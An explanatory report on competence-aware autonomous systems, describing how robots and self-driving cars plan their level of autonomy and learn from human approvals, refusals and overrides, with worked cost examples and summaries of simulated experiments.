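# Competence-aware autonomous systems: robots that learn when to act alone and when to involve a human

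## What does it mean for a robot to know its own competence?

A competence-aware system is a robot or vehicle that plans both what to do next and how much to involve a human in doing it. It learns how much human involvement to use as it operates, from when people approve, refuse or override its actions. The standard example is a self-driving car that comes up behind a parked truck on a road with one lane in each direction. To get past, the car must drive through the oncoming lane, but its sensors cannot detect oncoming traffic from behind the truck. The car can stop and wait in case the truck moves off, edge out to get a view, or go. An ordinary planner only picks one of these actions, while a competence-aware planner also picks whether the car should act alone, act while a person watches, ask first, or hand over control to a person.

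Connor Basich, Shlomo Zilberstein and others at the University of Massachusetts Amherst developed the framework with a colleague at the University of Texas at Austin and the Alliance Innovation Lab Silicon Valley, an industrial vehicle laboratory with ties to Nissan. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) introduced the framework. *Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest account and is the source of the truck example as told here. The US National Science Foundation and the Alliance laboratory supported the work.

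Before release, a manufacturer can test a car and allow it to drive itself only in certain conditions, such as on highways in daylight and clear weather. These limits are partly guesses about conditions that nobody tested. If they are too strict, the car asks for human help it does not need, and if they are too loose, it acts alone where it should not. Basich and colleagues point out that even developers who mean to be cautious can set the limits too loosely, because early tests can make a system look more capable than it is. In *Competence-Aware Systems for Long-Term Autonomy*, a short summary of his doctoral work, Basich (2020) expected a system's first policy to rely on humans too much or too little in many circumstances, with the waste and the chance of failure growing the longer nobody corrects it. The group therefore wanted a system that can revise its own level of autonomy for each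 situation after deployment.

### Levels of autonomy and human signals

The idea that autonomy comes in degrees long predates self-driving cars. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and their manipulators, and examined how the operator's work changes with the degree of automation. Nobody could then build a robot to do such work entirely by itself, so the question was how to divide a task between a distant operator and a computer of limited ability. Their scale of automation runs from a human who does everything to a computer that does everything, and later scales have largely kept that structure.

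By 1999 researchers in artificial intelligence were writing about *adjustable autonomy*, the ability of a system to change its level of autonomy while it carries out a plan, often by tightening or loosening the limits on what it may do alone. Competence-aware systems belong to this line of work. Basich and colleagues add an explicit model of several kinds of human feedback and a learned prediction of which kind the system will get. Much of the related research on switching control between human and machine had allowed only full autonomy or none.

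The scale most drivers will have come across is in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which the engineering body SAE first issued in 2014. It has six levels: 0 (no driving automation), 1 (driver assistance), 2 (partial automation), 3 (conditional automation), 4 (high automation) and 5 (full automation). The level applies to whichever feature is switched on at the time, and it describes the role the design gives the human, regardless of what the human actually does. SAE still counts someone who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control engaged as the driver. The scale is still debated, and *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) reviews its evolution and the criticisms of it.

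SAE's levels classify products, whereas the planner in a competence-aware system may choose a different level at every step. The framework permits any number of levels. The usual version has four, which drew on the SAE standard and the group's experience with a prototype vehicle.

| Level | What the human does | At the parked truck | Possible signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | Carries out the action | The driver steers round the truck | None |
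| 1, verified autonomy | Approves or refuses before the car acts | The car asks whether it may edge out | Approval, refusal |
| 2, supervised autonomy | Watches, ready to take over | The car edges out under the driver's eye | Override, silence |
| 3, unsupervised autonomy | Nothing; no human needs to attend | The car passes by itself | Usually silence |

The levels of autonomy that make sense can change in the middle of a manoeuvre. In their 2020 simulation of the obstacle problem, Basich and colleagues at first let the car choose only between asking and handing over while it was in its own lane. Once it was in the oncoming lane, it could choose only between supervision and handover, since stopping there to wait for an answer would be dangerous. The 2022 simulation left out verified autonomy because the decisions come second by second and asking before each one could be impractical or worse.

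The signals are deliberately crude. Approval and refusal (called "disapproval" in the papers) can be a spoken yes or no, or a tap on a touchscreen. An override is any braking, accelerating or steering by the human while the car is in control. The fourth possibility is silence. Basich and colleagues prefer these signals to numerical scores or full demonstrations because a system can store them compactly and link them to the human's intention without much ambiguity. But a light touch on the brake and a panicked grab at the wheel both count as one override, and the system isn't told the reason for either. The 2022 paper leaves the severity of feedback to future research.

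Silence from a driver who is watching the road is fair evidence that the manoeuvre looked acceptable, but at level 3 it may mean only that nobody was looking. The 2020 model avoids this problem by having no human in the loop at that level, while the 2022 model allows for a person who happens to be present and may take over.

None of this asks the human to fill in a form or label data. The signals arise from help that the person is giving anyway, which is a large part of the appeal for a vehicle that already has a safety driver. (The person can also be far away, as with the remote staff who assist some driverless fleets.)

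### The planning problem underneath

A planner must be able to compare courses of action with uncertain results before it can evaluate human help as an option. The framework uses a *stochastic shortest path problem* (SSP), a planning problem in which the aim is to reach a goal at the least expected cost. The "path" is a sequence of situations, which need not be places on a road map.

An SSP has a finite set of states, including a starting state and one or more goals. A state describes the situation in enough detail to plan with. For the parked truck, Basich and colleagues describe each state by the car's position, the position of any oncoming vehicle (which may be unknown), and whether that vehicle has given way. In each state the car has a set of actions. Each action has a cost and a set of transition probabilities, which give the chance of reaching each possible next state. In their simulation,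 every action has a cost of one unit, a crash has a high cost, and edging out reveals the oncoming lane.

A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every state. Its expected cost from a given state satisfies one equation:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = C(s,\pi(s)) + \sum_{s'} T(s,\pi(s),s')\,V^{\pi}(s')$$

Here π is the policy, and π(s) is the action it assigns to state s. C is the cost of that action, and T is the probability that it leads to the next state s′. The expected cost from s is the cost of that action plus the expected cost from the next state, averaged over the possible next states. At a goal, the remaining cost is zero. The best policy has the lowest expected cost.

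As an example with invented numbers, let the goal be an open road ahead and let every action cost 1. If the truck has a one-in-ten chance of driving off during each period of waiting, the policy "wait until it goes" has an expected cost V that satisfies V = 1 + 0.9V, so V is 10. For the policy "edge out, and pass when the lane is clear", suppose the car finds the lane clear six times in ten, in which case passing costs 1 more. The other four times it has to stop, and after each stop there is an even chance that the lane has cleared. The expected cost from that blocked position is 3, because 3 = 1 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3. The whole policy has an expected cost of 1 + 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3, or 2.8, which is much lower than the cost of waiting. Passing blind might take a single step, but if one attempt in twenty ends in a crash that costs 1,000, its expected cost is about 51.

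If the driver has abandoned the truck for good, the equation for the waiting policy becomes V = 1 + V, which has no finite solution because the car incurs a cost of 1 each period and never arrives. A *proper policy* reaches a goal with probability 1 from every state. Under the standard theory, a best policy is guaranteed to exist when there is at least one proper policy and every improper policy has infinite cost from some state. These conditions matter more when the plan involves humans, because a person who refuses every request can leave a car as stuck as an abandoned truck can.

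Basich and colleagues assume that the car has a full model of its driving problem, including costs and probabilities, and that the model is good enough wherever a human would let the car act alone. The system has to learn how likely the person is to give each signal and what the person does after taking control.

### Competence and technical ability

In everyday speech, a competent driver is one who drives well, and most technical uses of the word are similar. Basich and colleagues list several from machine learning, including the accuracy of a classifier and the set of problems that a program can solve, and note that all of them measure performance. This report calls this kind of competence *technical ability*, meaning how likely the robot is to carry out an action successfully and safely by itself, regardless of what any human thinks.

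The framework instead defines a system's *competence*, for a given action in a given situation, as the level of autonomy, from 0 to 3, that would have the lowest expected cost if the system knew exactly how the human responds. Competence therefore depends on both the robot and the person, and a change in the person's habits can change it even if the robot stays the same.

A car's competence can depend on its driver, as the costs in one of the 2022 simulations show. Manual driving costs the human 10, supervision costs 1, and an override adds 10. If we count only these costs and ignore the other levels, passing the truck under supervision has an expected cost of 1 plus 10 times the chance of an override. With a relaxed driver who takes over one time in twenty, that is 1.5, far below the 10 for handing over at the start. With a nervous driver who takes over nineteen times in twenty, it is 10.5,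 so handing over at the start has the lower cost. The same car, with the same sensors and skill, therefore has a competence of level 2 with the first driver and level 0 with the second. With these costs, supervision remains the better choice until the driver overrides nine times in ten, so a competence of level 2 doesn't mean that the car usually manages the manoeuvre unaided.

Basich and colleagues expect a robot's competence to usually match the highest level of autonomy that the human allows. The two can differ because a high level that provokes constant intervention can be worse overall than a lower one.

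One reason Basich and colleagues give for including the human in the definition of competence is that a measure based only on performance needs a cut-off. Somebody has to decide whether a robot is competent at a 95 per cent success rate or only at 99, and they consider such thresholds arbitrary. Using expected cost removes the cut-off, but somebody must still set the costs, and the example above shows how much depends on them.

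The other reason is that a person may have information the car lacks, such as the presence of black ice that its sensors cannot register, or a law against autonomous driving in a school zone. For this reason, Basich counts legal, ethical and trust-based factors as part of competence. A system that learns from refusals and overrides can respect such limits without representing why they exist, which the group considers an advantage. The group also draws on the everyday idea of a competent employee, who can tell when to get on with a task and when to ask for help. A new employee has to learn where that boundary lies.

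A robot can "know its own competence" in a fairly modest sense. It estimates how a human will respond to each action at each level of autonomy, and its planner uses those estimates to find the level that minimizes its cost function. The robot does not need to examine its own skill. Basich and colleagues accept that the system is therefore only as competent as the human authority (their term for the person who approves, refuses and overrides) believes it to be. Someone who underrates the system will limit its competence. Someone could also make the opposite error and let the system attempt what it cannot do. To prevent this, their method for refining the system's picture of the world relies on the human understanding the system well enough to stop it.

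## How does a robot plan its actions and its level of autonomy together?

A planner that treats human help as an option has to quantify that help, just as it has to estimate the chance that a lane is clear. A competence-aware system does this with three models. The domain model describes the driving problem, the autonomy model describes the levels of autonomy and where the car may use each one, and the feedback model predicts the person's responses. Basich and colleagues combine the three into one larger stochastic shortest path problem, which an ordinary solver can handle.

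### The three models

The domain model is the SSP already described, as in the parked truck example, and leaves out the human whom the robot can involve. The arithmetic below uses another simulation from the 2022 paper, in which Basich and colleagues had a car find its way across a map of roads and intersections modelled on Amherst, Massachusetts. At an intersection, the state records the car's heading, the number of other vehicles, and whether there are pedestrians or something blocking the view. On a road, it records the number of lanes and whether an obstruction blocks the car's own lane. Turning or going straight at an intersection costs 10 and always succeeds. Continuing along a road costs 1. Trying to overtake an obstruction also costs 1, and succeeds with a probability of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, depending on the number of lanes.

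The autonomy model has three parts, written ⟨L, κ, μ⟩. L is the set of levels, which need not form a single ranking because two levels can be compared only if the same one ranks higher on every task. The *autonomy profile* κ gives the levels that the car may currently use for each action in each state. In the Amherst simulation, κ initially allows all four levels on clear roads but excludes level 3 at intersections and behind obstructions. Some limits in κ are permanent, such as a legal ban or an ethical rule against handing control to a drowsy driver. Others are provisional, and a person can lift them later. The *cost of autonomy* μ covers what a level costs apart from the action itself and the person's effort. It includes the time a car spends waiting for a remote operator to answer and the extra energy for more detailed sensing.

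The feedback model, ⟨Σ, λ, ρ, τ⟩, describes the human. Σ is the set of signals: approval, refusal, override and silence. The *feedback profile* λ gives the probability of each signal for a given state, action and level. The human cost ρ covers the time the person could have spent on something else, along with effort and stress. For example, turning left by hand may take as long as watching the car do it, but it is more work. When the human has control, τ gives the probability of each next state.

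The car has to estimate λ and τ from experience. If it knew them from the start, it could compute its competence immediately and might not even need κ. Basich and colleagues point out that a person who reliably overrode every forbidden action would enforce the limits without the designers' help. But the operator has to enforce by hand every restriction that designers leave out of κ.

### Combining them

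The competence-aware system is the tuple

$$\langle \bar S, \bar A, \bar T, \bar C, \bar s_0, \bar G\rangle, \qquad \bar S = S \times L, \quad \bar A = A \times L$$

The bars mark the enlarged version of each part of the SSP. A state is a pair (s, l), where s is the situation on the road and l is the level at which the car took its last action. An action is a pair (a, l′), where a is a manoeuvre and l′ is the level at which to perform it. "Edge out while the driver watches" and "edge out alone" are therefore two different actions, with different costs and likely results. The starting state s̄₀ and the goals Ḡ are the original ones with a level attached, and designers can let the car reach its goal at any level.

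The state includes the last level of autonomy because people respond differently depending on what they have just been doing. A driver who is already supervising has a better idea of what the car is doing, and may be less likely to override it, than one who has only just looked up. Including the last level also lets designers add a small penalty for each change of level, which discourages the car from switching back and forth. However, a person who has driven manually ten times in a row is more tired than one who has done it once, and Basich and colleagues accept that remembering only the last level captures this difference poorly.

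The transition function T̄ gives the chance of each next state. The 2020 version by Basich and colleagues has one line for each level:

$$
\bar T =
\begin{cases}
\tau(s,a,s') & \text{if } l'=0\\
\lambda(\text{approval})\,T(s,a,s') + \lambda(\text{refusal})\,[s'=s] & \text{if } l'=1\\
\lambda(\text{silence})\,T(s,a,s') + \lambda(\text{override})\,\tau(s,a,s') & \text{if } l'=2\\
T(s,a,s') & \text{if } l'=3
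\end{cases}
$$

At level 0 the human drives, so only the human's transition probabilities τ matter. The car's own ability doesn't enter into it.

At level 1 the car asks before acting. If the person approves, the car acts and its own transition probabilities T apply. If the person refuses, the car stays where it is, which the square bracket represents by equaling 1 when the next state is the same as the current one and 0 otherwise. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) uses the same function and states the assumption that the car always gets an answer at this level, so the equation does not cover unanswered requests.

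At level 2 the car acts while the person watches. T applies if the person does not intervene, and τ applies if they override the car. At level 3 there is nobody to intervene, so the equation reduces to the domain model.

The 2022 paper changes two of these lines. An approved action now runs under supervision, so the person who approved it can still take over. Level 3 now follows the same formula as level 2, to account for the possibility that a person is present. Basich and colleagues expect overrides at level 3 to be rare, and in the Amherst simulation they set their probability to zero, which restores the 2020 line.

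Both versions use the same τ whether the human takes over calmly at level 0 or grabs the wheel at level 2. Because τ depends only on the state and the action, and starts from the situation before the car moved, the model cannot represent an override that comes a second too late as worse than a planned handover. Basich and colleagues leave out the process of transferring control for clarity, since it is a research problem of its own. For a car in the oncoming lane, treating both kinds of takeover alike is probably the most optimistic assumption in the equation.

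Every step now has three costs, and the planner needs a single number. The simplest method is a weighted sum:

$$\bar C = w_1 C + w_2\,\mu + w_3\,\rho$$

The weights set, for example, how much a minute of travel counts relative to a minute of a driver's attention. The framework does not determine what they should be. Basich and colleagues mention two alternatives to combining the costs into a single number: ranking them in strict order of priority, or capping some of them. They warn that the properties they prove for the single number may not hold for these alternatives.

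Finally, the autonomy profile limits which policies the planner may consider. If Π_κ is the set of policies that never choose a level outside κ, the planner looks for

$$\pi^* \in \arg\min_{\pi \in \Pi_\kappa} V^{\pi}(\bar s_0)$$

This makes κ a hard limit. The planner can never choose a forbidden level of autonomy, whereas it could accept a penalty if the benefit were large enough.

The initial choice of κ is a compromise. If κ permits only one level for each action, the car has no level to choose and the problem is no harder than planning ordinary driving, but κ may exclude the best policy. If κ permits every level, the best policy according to the car's model is always available, but the solver has more to search and the car may act at levels nobody wanted. Basich and colleagues recommend loose limits where failure would do little harm, such as on a highway that early tests found to be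 low-risk, and tight limits around pedestrians, in poor visibility or at crowded intersections.

### When supervision is worth its cost

The Amherst simulation uses the human costs given earlier for the truck: 10 for manual control, 1 for supervision and 10 more for an override. Asking for approval, which the truck simulation leaves out, has a cost of 2, plus 3 if the person refuses. Unsupervised driving has a human cost of 0. The planner multiplies any penalty that depends on the person's response by the probability of that response.

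Let p be the probability of an override. For a single step, the cost of supervision is

$$1 + 10p$$

This reaches 10, the cost of human control, at p = 0.9, the same break-even point as with the truck. The threshold is high because supervision saves 9 units whenever the car finishes the manoeuvre by itself and wastes only the 1 unit spent on watching when the person has to take over.

The calculation gives the costs equal weight, treats p as known and assumes that the person always completes the manoeuvre after taking over. It also leaves out the cost of the manoeuvre itself and whatever happens next, and this omission changes the answer for an action that often fails.

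In this example, a car's attempt to overtake an obstruction on the road succeeds half the time. A failed attempt leaves the car behind the obstruction, while a human driver always gets past. The person objects to one attempt in five, by refusing it at level 1 or overriding it at level 2. The table uses the 2020 transition function and assumes that the car keeps trying at the same level until it gets past.

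| Level | Chance of getting past in one attempt | Cost of one attempt | Expected cost until past |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | 1 | 1 + 10 = 11 | 11 |
| 1, verified | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 | 1 + 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 3.6 | 9 |
| 2, supervised | 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 | 1 + 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 4 | 6.7 |
| 3, unsupervised | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

An attempt at level 1 adds less to the total than one at level 2, but the total is higher at level 1 because a refusal leaves the car where it was, while an override at least gets it past the obstruction. The table also lets the car ask the same question again after a refusal, as the transition function permits. In the Amherst simulation, Basich and colleagues add a rule that the car must choose a different action after a refusal, as most people would want.

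Repeated attempts also move the point at which supervision stops being worthwhile. If q is the chance that an unassisted attempt succeeds, the expected cost V of overtaking under supervision satisfies

$$V = 2 + 10p + (1-p)(1-q)V, \qquad \text{so} \qquad V = \frac{2+10p}{q+(1-q)p}$$

Human control now has a cost of 11, including the manoeuvre. If the car succeeds in 80 per cent of attempts, supervision has a lower cost than human control as long as p is below about 0.87, close to the one-step answer. The threshold falls to 0.78 at 50 per cent success and to 0.17 at 20 per cent, where the person has to supervise one failed attempt after another. The 0.9 figure therefore applies only to actions that nearly always work. The planner corrects for this automatically because it solves the whole problem rather than a single step.

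Level 3 is clearly the best option in the table, and with these costs it always will be. A failed attempt to overtake does no damage in this simulation, so only κ stops the car from doing everything alone. In the truck simulation, the high cost of a crash discourages passing blind even without κ, but how well this works depends on how accurate the crash probabilities in the domain model are.

In both 2022 simulations, levels 1 (asking first) and 2 (acting under supervision) are never the best choice once the car has a perfect model of the human, as Basich and colleagues state in an appendix. This is because the simulated people follow fixed rules with a little noise, so they object to a given manoeuvre either nearly always or hardly ever. If they nearly always object, supervision carries a penalty of almost 11, compared with 10 for an immediate handover. If they hardly ever object, supervision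 carries a penalty of about 1, compared with 0 for driving unsupervised. In these simulations, the two levels help the car learn what the person will accept, but the results give little evidence of how well they would work as a permanent arrangement. With a real driver whose reactions are less predictable, asking or supervising would presumably remain the best option in more situations.

### Why the longer route can be cheaper

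So far, the car has chosen a level of autonomy for a manoeuvre it had to make. If it plans its actions and its level of autonomy together, it can also avoid the manoeuvre.

The best route depends on which intersections the driver lets the car cross alone. Suppose, using the Amherst costs and invented routes, that the direct route crosses three busy downtown intersections and the driver insists on handling each one. Each crossing costs 10 for the manoeuvre and 10 for the human, for a total of 60. A detour crosses five quiet intersections where the car can drive unsupervised, for a total of 50. The detour has the lower cost if it adds fewer than ten steps of ordinary road, which cost 1 each. For a driver who lets the car cross downtown alone, the direct route costs only 30, which is less than the detour.

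A system that chose its route before its levels of autonomy would miss this. It would go downtown, find that it needed help, and choose the least burdensome kind, even though it could have avoided downtown.

Basich and colleagues found such detours when they compared the car's first trip with its hundredth on four fixed routes. The later trips tended to avoid downtown Amherst, the university campus and other areas with many pedestrians, blocked views and single-lane roads. Their 2020 paper has a smaller example, a campus delivery robot that may learn to go round a parking lot instead of using crosswalks with poor visibility. The car, the delivery robot and the people who respond to them are all simulated.

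Whether such a detour is a good idea depends on how the cost function weights the driver's effort against travel time. The detour saves the driver some work but lengthens the passengers' trip, and with enough weight on travel time, the car would go through town instead. The cost function also leaves out the effect on learning. A car that avoids the places where it needs help gets less practice and feedback there, so its estimates for those places stay poor.

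### When the human refuses everything

A proper policy is certain to reach the goal from every state. Adding a human can leave the planner without such a policy, even when the driving problem by itself has one.

Basich and colleagues prove this with a simple case. A car has a single level of autonomy, at which it must ask a human before every action and may act only if the answer is yes. If the human answers no to every action in the starting state, the car can never leave that state, even if the roads are clear. No policy reaches the goal, so the expected cost is infinite. The same can happen if the autonomy profile excludes the only level at which the car could have made progress.

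They fix this by including a level like level 0, at which a human is certain to complete any action, possibly at a high cost. The car can then hand over and still arrive, however often the person refuses. With the Amherst costs, giving up on autonomy adds 10 to the cost of each action, which is high but finite. If the car can avoid every dead end on its way from the start, existing methods can also plan around them, and level 0 may not be necessary.

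The guarantee holds only if level 0 is available, meaning that the human is present, willing and able to finish the action, and κ permits the handover. This conflicts with the rule against handing control to a drowsy driver, which Basich and colleagues give as an example of an ethical constraint. If the driver is drowsy and the car may not proceed alone, the car is again in the situation described in the proof. A practical system would need another safe outcome, such as pulling over, and its designers would have to count that as a goal or supply another way to finish the trip.

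### The size of the problem, and what the car cannot see

The enlarged problem is harder to solve. Four levels of autonomy mean four times as many states and four times as many actions, so there are sixteen times as many combinations of the two. The truck simulation is small, with five positions for the car, five possible values for the oncoming vehicle and two for whether that vehicle has given way, which makes 50 states. Three actions give 150 combinations, and the simulation's three levels raise the number to 1,350. A city map with weather, traffic and pedestrians has far more combinations even before levels are added, and every extra feature multiplies the number again. To keep the computation manageable, Basich and colleagues use a solver that concentrates on states the car could reach from its starting point, and a restrictive κ reduces the search further.

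The state grows again if several people share the job of helping. *Semi-Autonomous Systems with Contextual Competence Awareness* (Mahmud, Basich and Zilberstein, 2023) adds each operator's condition and shared circumstances, such as the current demand for help.

A more basic restriction is that the car must know exactly which state it is in. The truck example seems to violate this, since the car cannot see the oncoming lane. Basich and colleagues address this by making "unknown" one of the values for the oncoming vehicle's position. The car can then be certain of its state even when it cannot see the lane, so the problem formally counts as fully observed.

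A robot's sensors rarely establish the true state of the world with certainty. A camera in the rain might support a 70 per cent chance that the lane is clear and a 30 per cent chance that a car is coming. Planners for *partially observed* problems use such a set of probabilities, called a belief, in place of a known state. Basich and colleagues see two difficulties for a competence-aware system. If the driver overrides the car at that moment, the car cannot tell whether to record the override against the clear lane or the occupied one, so its feedback profile may become inaccurate. It is also unclear how to define competence for a belief. The best level might be 3 if the lane is clear and 0 if it is not, and the definition has no rule for a mixture of the two. The researchers raise the possibility of defining competence over what the car observes instead of over the true state.

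The 2022 paper leaves this for future work. Basich's 2023 doctoral dissertation, *An Introspective Approach for Competence-Aware Autonomy*, still builds the main model for fully observed problems but presents a way to extend it to partially observed ones.

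## How does the robot learn from approvals, refusals and overrides?

A competence-aware system has to estimate how likely a person is to give each signal and how that person drives after taking over, because its designers supply neither. In the simulations, the car first treats every possible signal as equally likely, then replaces that guess with records of what the person did.

The car learns to predict how the person will respond, which does not make it a better driver. A refusal at an intersection raises the car's estimate of how often the person will refuse there, but does not teach it that crossing is bad. The planner then works out whether crossing is still worthwhile. Basich and colleagues use records of human driving only to predict what the person will do when in control, and they leave the car's own driving model unchanged. In some other research, a trainer scores a robot's actions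 and the robot learns to act in ways that earn high scores.

### One cycle of learning

Suppose the car reaches an intersection in the simulated Amherst and its policy is to turn left under supervision. The car starts the turn, and the person either lets it finish or takes over. The car then stores the state, the manoeuvre, the level of autonomy and the person's response as a labelled example, with the response as the label. If the person took over, the car also records where they drove, which improves its estimate of how that person drives.

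The car then updates both estimates and solves the planning problem again. The new policy may keep the turn under supervision, hand it over to the person, or avoid the intersection. Less often, the car may ask for permission to use a level that its autonomy profile excludes.

A few records can change a robot's plan, even if it learns by simple counting. Suppose the robot starts its count with one imaginary override and one imaginary silence, so that it estimates the chance of an override as one half, and then adds the real signals as they come in. After five supervised turns without an override, the estimate is one in seven. With the Amherst costs, the human cost of supervision falls from 6 to about 2.4. An override on the sixth turn would raise the estimate to one in four and the cost to 3.5.

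Counting each situation separately would be slow on a city map because most situations would have few or no records. For the 2022 simulations, Basich and colleagues used a random forest, which combines the outputs of a set of decision trees to give a probability for each signal. It bases its predictions on the features of the situation, so an override at one crowded intersection can raise the predicted chance of an override at similar ones.

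Generalizing in this way reduces the number of signals the robot needs, but it can also lead the robot to apply an approval to a situation where the person would have refused. Basich and colleagues therefore restricted generalization in their 2020 test of the parked truck problem. If the person let the car edge out with an oncoming vehicle far away, the car learned nothing about edging out with a vehicle at any other distance. It could still apply what it learned on one single-lane road to another.

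The method also assumes that each signal refers to the car's current action. If a driver brakes because the car seems about to pull out, the car would record an override of waiting, even though the driver did not object to waiting. *An Introspective Approach for Competence-Aware Autonomy* proposes an extension for feedback based on what the person expects the system to do next. The 2022 paper leaves signals about earlier actions for future work.

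### What each level reveals

Under verified autonomy, the car receives an approval or refusal as a label each time it asks, because the 2020 model assumes that the person always answers. But these labels show only how the person responds when asked. The feedback profile has a separate prediction for each level of autonomy, since a driver who readily agrees to a manoeuvre may still grab the wheel once the car starts moving.

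Under supervised autonomy, the label is whether or not the person overrides the car. Unlike a refusal, an override also shows the car what the person does next.

With the Amherst costs, whether a request or supervision is the less costly way to get a label depends on how likely the person is to object. If that probability is p at both levels, the average cost to the human is 2 + 3p for a request and 1 + 10p for supervision, so a request has the lower cost when p is above one in seven. This comparison leaves out the value of continuing the trip, which favours supervision.

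When the person drives, the car records how they handle the situation but gets no feedback on its own plan. A car that always hands over control at a certain intersection could record a hundred human drives through it and still have no data on whether the person would have let it try.

Unsupervised autonomy produces almost no labels, since usually nobody is watching. In the 2020 truck test, Basich and colleagues found that the best policy eventually used only unsupervised actions, so the car received no more information from the human and its learning levelled off. The designers want this outcome if the car has learned correctly, but the car's records will not show if it has learned incorrectly or if the person's view of the manoeuvre later changes.

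### Asking for a new level

Replanning alone cannot get a car to a level that its autonomy profile excludes, and the car has no records of how the person would respond to that level. Reinforcement learning systems, which learn by trial and error, usually solve this by occasionally trying unfamiliar options. A car that did this on the road might drive unsupervised where nobody wanted it to. Basich and colleagues therefore use *gated exploration*, in which the car must get a human's permission before it tries a new level.

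For a given manoeuvre in a given state, the procedure first lists the autonomy levels the car may already use and any levels adjacent to them. With the usual four levels, a car that may only hand over or ask first can be considered for supervised autonomy, but not yet for acting alone.

It then computes q for each level on the list. This is the expected total cost of carrying out the manoeuvre at that level and following the best policy afterwards, according to the current feedback profile. Finally, it draws one level at random, with better odds for cheaper levels:

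$$P(l') = \frac{\exp(-q(s,a,l'))}{\sum_{l''} \exp(-q(s,a,l''))}$$

The sum covers only the levels on the list. If the car is already allowed to use the level it draws, nothing changes. Otherwise it asks the human, and adds the level to the autonomy profile for that manoeuvre in that state only if the human approves.

Suppose the car is on its last step past the parked truck. It is allowed to hand over control or drive under supervision, and it estimates the chance of an override at one in ten. With the costs used in the truck simulation, the step costs 11 under human control, 3 under supervision and 1 unsupervised. The formula gives unsupervised autonomy an 88 per cent chance, supervision 12 per cent and human control about 1 in 25,000. The car would therefore usually ask to act alone.

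The formula is sensitive to the units of cost. Multiplying every cost by ten would not change the best policy, but the car would almost always draw the lowest-cost level.

For their experiments, Basich and colleagues used a variant that spreads the draws more evenly. Each level has a score, called its potential, which rises each round by the probability that the formula gives that level, up to a maximum of 1. When the car draws a level, its potential drops to 0. The draw uses the potentials instead of the costs. Because the potentials stay between 0 and 1, no level can be more than about 2.7 times as likely as another. The variant also makes the car less likely to repeat a request straight after a refusal.

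Basich and colleagues give the example of a car that may use every level except unsupervised autonomy for overtaking. It learns that the driver rarely intervenes in daylight, with clear visibility and little traffic, so it asks to overtake unsupervised under those conditions. If the driver agrees, the car still may not overtake unsupervised at night.

A system is *level-safe* if its autonomy profile never includes a level that the human would not allow. Basich and colleagues prove that if the initial profile is level-safe, gated exploration keeps it so. This is because the car can add a level only after the human has granted it.

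However, level-safety concerns permission and does not rule out accidents. Under the definition, a person allows a level if there is any probability above zero that they would grant it. A distracted driver who would say yes by mistake one time in a hundred therefore allows that level.

The published rule adds levels but never removes them. If the person starts overriding the car more often under supervision, the planner can respond by handing over control instead. But if the car is already acting alone, there may be nobody to override it. Designers could let people withdraw a permission, which a practical system would presumably need.

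### A delivery robot on a simulated campus

All the people in the experiments below are computer programs that follow fixed rules, with some random signals mixed in to represent human error.

In their 2020 paper, Basich and colleagues simulated a robot that delivered packages between rooms on a campus. It had to use crosswalks with no, light or heavy traffic and get through blue, green and red doors. The robot could see a door's colour, but the meaning of the colours changed from building to building, so it had to learn from the human which doors it could open. Some crosswalks had poor visibility, which the robot's model did not include. At crosswalks and doors, the robot could at first only ask for approval or hand over control to the human. Everywhere else it could act alone.

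In one experiment the robot repeated the same delivery, and the table shows how often it used each level.

| Level | Trip 0 | Trip 25 | Trip 100 | Trip 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | 12.5% | 25.0% | 18.2% | 12.5% |
| Verified | 45.8% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Supervised | 0% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Unsupervised | 41.7% | 12.5% | 81.8% | 87.5% |

On the first trip, the robot asked for approval for nearly half of its actions. By trip 25 it was carrying out half of them under supervision, a level it could not use at crosswalks and doors at first. By trip 100 it no longer asked for approval or acted under supervision. This fits the rule about adjacent levels, which required the robot to get permission for supervised autonomy before it could ask to act alone. Basich and colleagues attribute the final pattern to the costs of this particular task and do not expect it everywhere.

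The share of actions under human control was 12.5 per cent on both the first trip and the last, so the robot did not simply learn to do everything alone. The percentages probably come from small numbers of actions, since one action in eight is exactly 12.5 per cent and two in eleven is 18.2. One or two actions could noticeably change the figures for a trip. The paper does not explain the fall in unsupervised actions at trip 25, which may reflect a different route or number of attempts at the obstacles.

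Basich and colleagues measure success by *level-optimality*, the share of states in which the system acts at its competence. On the repeated delivery, the robot reached almost 100 per cent by trip 150, counting only the states it could still encounter under its policy. This took about 275 signals.

In a second experiment, the robot had a new starting room and destination on each trip. It needed about 375 signals and 450 trips to get close to 100 per cent across the whole campus. That is three times as many trips as in the first experiment but only about a third more signals, because most of the signals came early. The results are averages over ten runs, which varied little.

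The 275 signals, spread over 150 trips, average fewer than two per trip. That might be reasonable for an employee who looks after the robot, but it is less reasonable for a passer-by asked to hold a door.

### Driving around Amherst

For the 2022 navigation experiment, Basich and colleagues wrote rules for when the simulated person would object at intersections and behind obstructions. On a single-lane road, the person always preferred to overtake an obstruction themselves. The person objected to a right turn only if something blocked the view and both a pedestrian and at least one other vehicle were present. The rules for left turns, U-turns and going straight were stricter. For example, a blocked view and a pedestrian were enough for an objection, even with no other vehicle.

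The person did not always follow these rules. A *consistency* of 0.9 means the person followed them 90 per cent of the time and otherwise chose at random from the signals available at that level.

On one fixed route, with a person whose consistency was 0.9, the car needed fewer than 40 signals to improve both its predicted cost and its average actual cost over 100 simulations. Its actual cost was much lower than that of a car that ignored the person when planning and relied on them to override it when necessary.

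That comparison shows that planning for human responses helps, but not how much of the gain comes from this particular method, because the other car always drove under supervision and never learned where the person would intervene. That car's count of signals grew in proportion to the number of trips, as expected of a car that repeats its mistakes. A comparison with a car that kept a simple list of places where the driver had taken over would have been a harder test.

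In the other tests, the car drove a different random route on each of 100 trips. With every simulated person, it reached 100 per cent level-optimality in all the states it could encounter. Reaching 100 per cent took roughly twice as many signals with a consistency of 0.8 as with 0.9 or 1.0.

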